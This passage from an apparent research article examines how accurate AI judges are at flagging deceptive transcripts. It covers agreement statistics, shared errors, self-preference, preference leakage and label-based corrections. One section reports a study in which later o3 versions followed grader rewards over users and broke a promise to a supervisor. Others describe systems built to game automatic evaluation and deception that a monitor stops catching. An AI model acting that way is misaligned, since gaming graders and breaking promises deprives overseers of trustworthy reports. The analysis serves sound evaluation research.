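If three judges are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, each pair agrees 68% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 80%. If the judges are just as accurate but tend to make the same mistakes, each pair might agree 92% of the time. Then m is 0.84, c is about 0.92, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 96%, even though each judge is still wrong on 20% of items. Any two judges are now both wrong on 16% of items, compared with 4% when their errors are independent. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree and the formula would give 100%, as when J scores itself.

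*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes, so this problem is realistic.

Adding a fourth judge lets the evaluator partly check the assumption of independence, because four judges have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies. If the judges' errors are independent, m₁₂ × m₃₄ must equal m₁₃ × m₂₄. This equation will usually fail if only two of the judges share errors, but it holds if all four share errors to the same degree. For example, if every pair agrees 92% of the time, the judges pass the check and the formula still gives an accuracy of 96%.

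The other failure comes from taking a square root, which leaves the sign of c undetermined. Three judges that are each wrong 80% of the time have c = −0.6. If their errors are independent, each pair agrees 68% of the time, the same as judges with c = 0.6, because (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.6 × 0.6. Fu and colleagues say that the equations give the accuracies only "up to sign", and they assume that the sources are better than random on average.

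Judges usually do better than chance, but the rubric that rewarded concealed mistakes does worse. It catches 10% of deceptive transcripts and passes 67% of honest ones, so it would be right only 38% of the time on an even mixture of the two.

A little outside evidence is enough to establish whether the judges are right more often than wrong. If one judge correctly answers three items with known answers, that result favours 80% accuracy over 20% by a ratio of 4³ = 64. Each pair of judges agrees more often than not, so if one judge is usually right, the other two must be as well. But three known items would do very little to distinguish 80% accuracy from 96%.

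### Dawid and Skene's method

The assumption that judges are equally accurate on both classes is false for J, which correctly classifies 60% of deceptive transcripts and 95% of honest ones. If three judges had J's accuracies and made independent errors within each class, each pair would agree on about 86.7% of the original transcripts. The simple formula would then give an accuracy of 92.8%, which is close to the true 91.5% but does not show that each judge misses 40% of deceptive transcripts.

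An older method avoids this problem by giving each judge a separate error rate for each class. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where observers may record different things and nobody knows the true answer. In one of their examples, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses this example.

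Under their model, the probability of a particular set of verdicts on one item is:

Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of items in class k, yⱼ is judge j's verdict, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability that judge j gives that verdict to an item of class k. For J, θ(deceptive, flag) is 60% and θ(honest, flag) is 5%. Π multiplies the terms for all the judges, and Σ adds the results for all the classes.

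The method searches for the shares and error rates that make the observed verdicts most probable. It usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label. It scores every judge against these labels, revises the labels by giving more weight to the judges that scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A judge that often disagrees with high-scoring judges gets a poor score.

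The method needs two assumptions that the verdicts themselves can't supply. The first is that the judges' errors are independent within each class, which justifies multiplying the terms. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. The second is that the judges are right more often than wrong. It is needed to determine which class is "deceptive", because swapping the names of the two classes fits the verdicts equally well. Pullin and colleagues build in this assumption with a default setting that acts like eight imaginary past ratings per class, 60% of them correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, relies on the same assumption when it chooses the names that best match the majority votes.

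One judge can therefore score badly on this method, but the panel as a whole can't easily do so. If all the judges pass the same deceptive transcript, their verdicts look the same as unanimous verdicts on an honest one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* makes this point about a simpler measure of uncertainty based on how the votes divide, which is zero whenever the panel is unanimous, whether or not the verdict is correct.

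Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that knowing each judge's accuracy doesn't correct for errors the judges share. In one of their examples, a method that assumes independence uses the correct accuracy for each of three judges and still picks the wrong label with near certainty, because it counts their agreement as separate pieces of evidence.

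Dependence between judges can be useful to an evaluator who understands it. Suppose each of many judges flags half of the items in every class, but the judges tend to vote together on one class and independently on the other. The amount of agreement then identifies an item's class almost perfectly, even though a single verdict gives no information about it. Balasubramanian and colleagues build models that account for judges voting together, and these did better than the older methods on three real tasks. But the evaluator still needs a reason to think that a given pattern of agreement comes from the truth and not from a shared mistake.

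### Corrada-Emmanuel's theorem and alarms

In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) solves the three-judge problem exactly, without assuming equal accuracy on both classes. Three judges can give eight patterns of yes-or-no verdicts. If their errors on the test are independent, only two sets of accuracies fit how often each pattern occurs. Corrada-Emmanuel assumes that the set with the higher total accuracy is correct. This is weaker than assuming that every judge beats chance on both classes.

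In one experiment, small neural networks used US census records to predict whether people had jobs, with the two possible answers labelled A and B. On 553 of the 20,000 test records, the first two networks answered A and the third answered B. The majority was wrong on 385 of these, and the method estimated 420. On another 3,534 records, the first two answered B and the third answered A. The majority was wrong on 252 of these, and the method estimated 264. The estimates therefore correctly implied that a lone B from the third network was usually right and a lone A usually wrong.

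The networks' errors were nearly independent because Corrada-Emmanuel had trained them on separate records and separate kinds of information. A laboratory that buys access to three large language models can't arrange this, since the developers have already trained them on much of the same text.

The method can sometimes detect dependent errors. Accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational estimate shows that the errors were not exactly independent. It doesn't show how far off the estimates are, however, because chance alone makes errors slightly dependent on most finite tests. The check also misses some sets of dependent judges, because their estimates are rational. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, acknowledges that the independence-based method has "blind spots" when errors are slightly correlated.

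*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and draws a weaker conclusion. Its method checks whether any possible set of correct answers would let all the judges meet a requirement set by the user. If none would, at least one judge has failed the requirement, and the method raises an alarm.

Suppose a laboratory requires J and another judge, K, each to be at least 90% accurate on 1,000 transcripts, so together they may make at most 200 mistakes. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 250 transcripts, at least one has missed the requirement. This is true no matter how their errors are related, but it doesn't show which judge failed.

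In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers graded the same 25 comparisons of two answers, A and B. GPT-4 graded 5 as wins for A, 10 as wins for B and 10 as ties, while the researchers' counts were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports that no answer key would make both graders more than 50% accurate on every grade, but its published counts do allow one. If the correct grades were 7 wins for A, 13 for B and 5 ties, GPT-4 could be right on 5, 10 and 5 of them, and the researchers on 4, 13 and 3. The alarm therefore should not have gone off. This mistake is in the example and doesn't affect the logic of the method.

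The alarm depends on the user's requirement and on the assumption that each item has a correct answer. If people disagree about what counts as deception, the alarm may go off because the question has no agreed answer, rather than because the judges are faulty. The absence of an alarm is also only weak evidence that the judges are right, since judges that make all the same mistakes never disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel states that logical consistency can't show that agreeing judges are right.

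### Judges with bounded error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, ask how often a target model fails when an imperfect judge does most of the labelling. Let θ be the true failure rate, TPR the share of failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. Then:

share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

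For J the expected flag rate is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.105, which matches its 105 flags in 1,000. The evaluator wants to infer θ from the flags, but many combinations of θ and error rates fit them. A perfect judge would flag 10.5% of transcripts if 10.5% were deceptive, and a judge with a 10.5% false-alarm rate would flag the same share if none were.

Shen and colleagues narrow this down by using a small set of human-labelled outputs to calculate a range for each of the judge's two error rates, with a 75% chance that each range contains the true value. Then they find the values within those ranges that make all the data most probable, including the judge's verdicts on a much larger set without human labels. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) was up to about 9% lower than that of rival methods.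 A version with separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

The method needs human labels for the small set, and it assumes that the judge J has the same error rates on the large set as on the small one. If the labels came instead from a model that shares J's errors, J's missed deceptions would count as correct passes, and the ranges would center on error rates that are too low.

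Collecting more verdicts from J wouldn't solve this. Shen and colleagues prove that if an evaluator fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values, her estimate of θ stays biased however much data she adds. Suppose 10% of transcripts are deceptive, and J flags 60% of those and 5% of the honest ones. If she relies on J's flags alone and sets the false-alarm rate at 3%, she will estimate that 13.2% of transcripts are deceptive. If she gets the false-alarm rate right but assumes J catches 62% of deception, she will estimate 9.6%. When deception is rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more because most transcripts are honest. This also makes it the easier of the two rates to measure from a random sample.

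## What experiments show when judges are checked with related models

Labels from a related model are weaker evidence that a judge is accurate the more often they repeat the judge's mistakes, and several groups have measured how often this happens. But a judge can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to circularity. A judge that passes 40% of deceptive transcripts regardless of which model produced them is just inaccurate. If it passes more of them when a related model produced them, or if a related model's labels repeat its mistakes, checking it with related models will make it look better than it is. To distinguish these cases, an experiment has to compare related and unrelated models on outputs of similar quality.

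### Whether judges prefer their own answers

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had language models compare summaries of news articles, including their own. The judges tended to choose the summaries they had written, and this self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own summaries.

A judge may prefer its own summary because that summary is better, so the preference alone doesn't establish bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for quality by subtracting a separate "gold" score for each answer from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and their gold scores average 7, its bias is one point.

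Another problem remains even when the true quality is known. A judge that got a question wrong is badly placed to grade answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again:

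excess self-preference = average of [s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)]

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B as judge voted for a wrong answer over a better one with an average probability of 62.0% when the wrong answer was its own and about 42.7% when it was another model's, a difference of 19.3 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B showed no self-preference, with a probability of 30.6% for its own wrong answers and about 35.7% for other models'.

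Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. That share reflects inaccuracy, which is still a serious fault, since a judge that votes for 43% of other models' wrong answers judges those questions poorly. Only the remaining 10.4% suggests that who wrote an answer affects the judge's vote.

When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed negative self-preference, between −17.8 and −22.8 points. However, GPT-5, a later model from the same developer, supplied the reference labels. If GPT-5 favours the same kinds of summaries as the older models, it would have labelled some of their undeserved wins as deserved, and those cases would have dropped out of the calculation. Roytburg and colleagues tuned GPT-5's prompt on a small human-checked sample and recommend human labels for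 future studies.

Two later studies reached different results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for two judges that gave inflated ratings. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between scores for its own selections and scores for others', but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge in one experiment ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

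The two studies may both be right. The first reports an average over judges that varied widely, and the average can be near zero even when some judges are strongly biased. The second compares each judge with a panel, and a gap between the two doesn't show which one is wrong. A laboratory that uses J needs to know J's own bias, measured against labels that came from neither J nor a related model.

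### Preference leakage through training data

A developer can avoid self-preference by never letting a judge grade its own answers. But developers often train new models on an existing model's answers, and the new model may pick up the existing model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models judged the resulting "student" models against one another on Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

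The preference leakage score measures how much a student model's win rate rises when the judge is the model that wrote the student's training answers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate with GPT-4o as the judge is 20% above its average. If Gemini's student gains as much when Gemini judges, the score for the pair is 20%.

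| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data. For Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 23.6% when those two models judged. It fell to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, and there was no safe threshold. When the judge's only contribution to the training data was its preferences between pairs of answers, the score was 5.2%.

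The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify them, the judges were right between 30% and 53% of the time. But a small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' training had left detectable traces. Some of these traces were stylistic. In a later test of the GPT and Gemini pair, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

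These results are good evidence of dependence, because inaccuracy alone wouldn't explain why the preference follows the source of the training data. But the score compares two judges with each other, not with the truth. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may score near zero because neither favours its own student, or because they have similar preferences and both favour both students.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on answers from models trained on the outputs of GPT-4 or related models. GPT-4's mistakes favoured these models by 17.8 percentage points. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced the gap to 15.6 points, while paraphrasing the answers raised it to 18.7. An adjustment calculated from a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. To attribute the original gap to leakage, we would also need to know how an unrelated judge did on the same answers.

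Preference leakage directly affects the scores of target models, but it can also corrupt the validation of a judge. If the target model was trained on answers from models related to the judge, and another related model supplies the reference labels, the judge and the labelling model may overrate the same outputs. Those shared errors are then counted as correct judgements.

### How often models make the same mistakes

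Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, even if neither was trained on the other's answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure this overlap using a statistic called CAPA (κₚ). It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement with expected agreement. In CAPA, observed agreement is how often two models give the same answer, weighting each answer by the probability the model assigns to it. Expected agreement is how often they would give the same answer if each kept its accuracy but their errors were independent.

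Suppose J and another judge, K, are each right about 91.5% of transcripts and agree on 95%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 84.4%, so κₚ is (95 − 84.4) / (100 − 84.4), or about 0.68. In 1,000 transcripts, they would share 60 mistakes and each make another 25 alone. Scored against K's labels, J would appear to be 95% accurate, which is higher than its true accuracy of 91.5%. With independent errors, it would appear to be 84.4% accurate, which is lower. Mistakes in the labels can therefore make J look better or worse, depending on how many of them J shares.

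Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation arose because more accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions,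 Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

The judge overrated both models, its relative by 30 points and the Llama model by 16. If free-text accuracy was the same as multiple-choice accuracy and the judge passed every correct answer, it also passed about half of its relative's wrong answers and about a third of the Llama model's. The extra leniency toward its relative would distort a check between related models.

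Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. If this still holds for current models, a better labelling model would give J fewer wrong labels, but J would share a larger proportion of the remaining errors. The study could not change a model's similarity while keeping its ability fixed, so its correlations do not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

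Later work supports the same conclusion. Kohli estimated that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, so using models from different developers had not made the judges independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites one study that found judges preferred outputs from their own model family after adjusting for quality, and another that found this preference even when judges used rubrics.

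Shared errors can also make a poor measurement look valid. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with ratings of what they did. AI judges' ratings agreed with the self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the difference. A researcher who checked the self-descriptions only against AI ratings might have concluded that they were accurate, which the human ratings do not support.

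### Search systems that contain their own judge

The clearest experiments on circularity come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Traditionally, people grade how relevant each document is to a query, and researchers score a system by whether it puts the most relevant documents first. AI judges can now do the grading, but developers can also put a judge inside a search system to sort the results before the user sees them.

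Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, show why scoring such a system with the same judge is circular. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks documents mainly by how well their words match the query. If we define the ten documents BM25 ranks highest as the relevant ones, BM25 gets a perfect score for its first ten results, however bad they are. Scoring J against its own verdicts is circular in the same way.

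To measure the effect, Dietz and colleagues used 60 systems from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. They took relevance grades from UMBRELA, an AI judge, and scored each system with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards systems for placing relevant documents near the top. They then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the human one, using Kendall's tau:

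τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs of systems that the two rankings order differently)

Few of the original systems contained an AI judge. UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered about 8% of pairs of systems differently, so tau was 0.84. Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new results with both sets of labels. The share of pairs ordered differently rose to 18%, and tau fell to 0.63. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44, so the rankings disagreed on roughly 28% of pairs.

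After sorting by UMBRELA's grades, twelve systems scored above 0.95 when judged by UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human labels. The sorting had also improved the systems' scores on human labels, so UMBRELA was a useful component, but its own scores couldn't be used to measure how much it had helped.

The high scores are circular because the same grades were used to sort the documents and to score the sorting. The fall in tau is harder to interpret. Sorting every system's results with the same grades probably made the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank, even for an independent judge. Re-sorting the results with a different judge of similar quality would help separate this effect from circularity.

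Circularity can also help a developer get a high score. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, describe a TREC submission that Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz cite as a warning. Its designers built it to do well under automatic evaluation, and it ranked fifth by that measure but 28th when human assessors judged it.

### Why changing the judge may not be enough

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this problem will grow through a process she calls the co-adaptation spiral:

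1. Researchers compare an AI judge with human assessors on existing systems and find good agreement.
2. Developers discover that the judge also improves search systems, and build it into new ones.
3. More and more of the systems awaiting evaluation contain the judge or something like it.
4. The judge gives these systems high scores partly because they already use its signal, and the scores encourage more developers to do the same.

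The original comparison with human assessors was not circular, but most of the systems it covered did not contain the judge, so it provides little evidence of how well the judge will evaluate systems that do.

The usual safeguards include combining several judges, hiding the labels and varying the prompt. Dietz objects that developers can build these into their systems too. A developer can train a system against a panel of judges, and a new prompt changes the wording of the question without changing what the judge tends to approve. Hidden labels help only if a model can't guess them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter account of the argument, adds that changing model families doesn't solve the problem, because different families learn from much of the same text.

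This is stricter than the advice Dietz and colleagues gave in 2025, which included rotating or combining judges, hiding the prompts and reserving one family of models for evaluation. The findings on shared mistakes support the stricter view of model families. But the argument shows only that each safeguard can fail, not how much protection is left when developers haven't trained against that particular judge. Dietz and colleagues report no measurements of this.

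Dietz holds that human judgment can't become a reusable component in the same way. One objection is that developers routinely train models on human ratings, so a system can also learn to satisfy past raters. Her recommendation to collect fresh human judgments on current systems in every round of evaluation partly answers this, because developers can't build in ratings that nobody has made yet.

Dietz also describes a limit on judges' accuracy that is unrelated to circularity. A judge can recognise differences between answers only as far as its own knowledge allows, so it may be unable to tell the best systems apart even if none of them contains an AI model.

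### Evidence against a general bias towards AI

In March 2025, Balog and colleagues reported two results from their own experiments that seem to conflict. Their AI judges appeared to favour search systems that used language models, but showed no preference for text written by a language model.

The first result comes from comparing AI rankers with "oracle" rankings, which were made by sorting documents by human relevance labels and then, in some versions, swapping a few good results with bad ones. The oracles in the main comparison scored higher than the AI rankers under human labels but lower under the AI judges. The table gives three of the NDCG scores for 43 queries from 2019.

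| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 |
| Ranker using Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 |

Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias towards AI rankers, but the comparison with the oracles is itself circular, because the same human labels were used to rank the perfect oracle's documents and to score that ranking. A second group of people who disagreed with some of those labels would probably also have given the oracle a lower score than the first group did.

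BM25 is a better comparison because it uses neither a language model nor the human labels. The judge raised BM25's score by about as much as the Gemini ranker's. So the judge was inaccurate, because it was lenient to both, but there is only weak evidence that it favoured the Gemini ranker. That evidence is that the Gemini ranker's score rose about as much even though it started closer to the maximum of 1 and had less room to rise.

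The second result comes from 4,000 query-document pairs, spread evenly over four levels of relevance. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each document, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. If the judge favoured text from its own family, the rewritten documents should have received higher grades, but slightly more of them than of the originals received low grades. Replacing the original documents with rewritten ones in the perfect oracle's results changed its scores from 0.883 to 0.868 for 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 for 2020, and neither change was statistically significant.

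This is consistent with the studies that found bias, because they gave the judge different things to respond to. Rewriting a document changes its style but is supposed to keep its content, and the judge had to decide only whether that content answered a query. In the preference leakage study, judges chose the better of two open-ended answers, where style can matter a lot. The effect was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, the judge could make the same mistake as the model it was marking, whereas rewriting an accurate document shouldn't introduce mistakes. In the UMBRELA experiment, the judge's own earlier decisions had determined the order it scored.

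If this explanation is right, AI authorship alone may make little difference, and bias should appear when an output shares the judge's mistakes, decisions or stylistic preferences. Researchers could test this by having several models rewrite the same answers, some of them wrong. Judges related and unrelated to each model would then mark every version, once for correctness and once for overall quality. Comparing their marks with human labels for every answer would show whether judges make more errors on versions written by related models, and on which of the two tasks.

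### Training a model to satisfy its grader

A judge can also shape the outputs it later assesses by supplying rewards during training. The target model can then earn a high reward either by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever the judge rewards. These look the same as long as the judge rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish following a grader from following users. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which an automatic grader rewards code in style A and users prefer style B. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If 90% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's used style A, the gap would be 60 percentage points, and the model would be following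 the grader more than the users.

The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and in most tests it identified that party. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more, whether these conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership, or European law. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

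Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
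| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not explain the trend. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in one style of code rose from 33 to 86 points.

The study is evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what its grader rewards, at least on coding tasks and before safety training. If the grader is also the judge, it will assess outputs that the model has already adapted to it. The study doesn't measure any judge's accuracy, so it isn't evidence that a particular validation was circular.

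This could make J much worse at detecting deception without changing its accuracy much. Suppose training with J's verdicts as rewards eliminates the kinds of deception J catches, so that the only deceptive transcripts among the next 1,000 are 40 that J misses. If J still wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, its accuracy is 91.2%, down from 91.5%, but it detects none of the deception. The evaluator's old validation would still give a detection rate of 60%. If she used a related model with the same blind spots to label the new transcripts, that model would label all 40 deceptive ones "honest".

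## How outside labels break the circle, and how far they reach

An evaluator who used the logs to label a random sample of 200 transcripts from the retrained target model would learn that J no longer catches any deception. The sample should contain about eight deceptive transcripts, and J would have passed all of them. If J still caught 60% of deception, it would pass all eight in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. A small set of labels from outside the circle can therefore break it.

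### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

Suppose J has judged 10,000 transcripts and flagged 1,200 of them, or 12%. The evaluator wants to know what share is deceptive, so she draws 200 at random and labels them from the logs. She finds that 20 are deceptive and 180 are honest. J flagged 12 of these 20 and 9 of the 180, a total of 21, or 10.5% of the sample.

In the sample, J's flag rate is half a percentage point higher than the true rate of deception. She subtracts that half point from J's flag rate on the whole set and gets 11.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this estimator as:

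θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here θ̂ is the estimated rate of deception, p̂ is J's flag rate on the large set, and m is the number of labelled transcripts. Ŷⱼ is 1 if J flagged labelled transcript j and 0 if not. Yⱼ is 1 if that transcript is deceptive and 0 if honest. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and over many random samples its estimates average out to the true rate, however bad the judge is. For example, if J flagged everything, its flag rate would be 100% in both the large set and the labelled sample, so the two rates would cancel and leave the share of labelled transcripts that the evaluator herself found deceptive.

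If J supplied the labels, every Yⱼ would equal Ŷⱼ. The correction would then be zero, and she would get J's own 12% back.

A judge with little to contribute can make the basic estimate noisier than the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight, λ, which we can write as:

θ̂ = deceptive share of the sample + λ × (J's flag rate overall − J's flag rate in the sample)

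The evaluator ignores J when λ is 0 and uses the basic estimator when λ is 1. When one transcript in ten is deceptive, the best λ for a judge with J's error rates is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 10.8%. J helps by indicating that the sample probably contained slightly too few deceptive transcripts, since it flagged a larger share of the large set than of the sample.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer an older correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It uses the sample to estimate J's two error rates and then rearranges the formula that Shen and colleagues use for the share flagged:

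θ̂ = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For J this gives (12 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 12.7%. The advantage appears when the share of deceptive transcripts changes after the audit. Suppose that next month 30% of transcripts are deceptive and J's error rates haven't changed, so it flags 21.5%. If the evaluator reuses last month's half-point correction, she will estimate 21%. The error-rate method gives (21.5 − 5) / (60 − 5), which is 30%.

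The disadvantage of the error-rate method is noise. With 200 labels from the original population, its standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for ignoring J and counting the deceptive transcripts in the sample. Using J therefore makes the estimate worse here, and the method is worth using only if the evaluator needs to apply the results to transcripts she hasn't sampled.

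### What the audit shows about J

The evaluator also wants to know how good J is. It caught 12 of the 20 deceptive transcripts, so the obvious estimate of its catch rate is 60%. To find the range of rates that fit this result, she can use a standard approximation that Lee and colleagues also build on, which adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the count:

(12 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 58.3%

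The 95% interval is this figure plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

58.3% ± 1.96 × √(0.583 × 0.417 / 24) = 58.3% ± 19.7%

J's catch rate is therefore somewhere between about 39% and 78%. The interval is wide because only 20 of the 200 labeled transcripts are deceptive. The same method, applied to the other 180, puts the false-alarm rate between about 3% and 9%. To estimate the catch rate to within 5 percentage points, she would need about 370 deceptive transcripts, so she would have to label about 3,700 randomly chosen transcripts.

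Labelling only the transcripts that J flagged would save work, but she would then learn only how many flags are correct. She would learn nothing about the deception J missed, because every missed case is among the transcripts J passed.

Even so, the audit is real evidence about J, and what remains uncertain is ordinary sampling error, which more labels will reduce.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

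Even a very large number of cheap AI verdicts may not make up for having few true labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much such verdicts can help in measuring a target model's performance. Let b be the share of the target model's outputs that are actually good, and AG the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If AG is at least one half and no higher than b, no unbiased method can make n true labels worth more than 2n, however many verdicts the judge adds.

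The proof has two parts. The first concerns ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The verdicts account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true labels, and only labels can settle the rest. With unlimited verdicts, n labels are therefore worth at most:

n / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that, if we treat the judge as a black box, no unbiased method does better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

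The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the theorem's condition, which means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the target model has bad outputs. Suppose the target model produces 10 bad outputs in 100 and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If the judge passes all 10 bad outputs, its verdicts are useless. At best, it catches all 10 and wrongly flags 10 good ones, so half of its flags are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. As bad outputs become rarer, the best possible ρ² approaches one half.

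Dorner and colleagues present the theorem as a claim about weak judges of strong models. It also applies to a very capable judge looking for something rare, because its condition compares only two percentages. If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, the theorem applies to every judge that is less than 99.9% accurate.

The theorem narrowly fails to apply to J on the original transcripts, because J is right about 91.5% of them and the target model is honest in only 90%. But J's ρ² is only 0.29, so 200 labels combined with any number of J's verdicts are worth at most about 280 labels. The judge that always answers "honest" agrees with the truth 90% of the time but saves no labels, so a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any savings.

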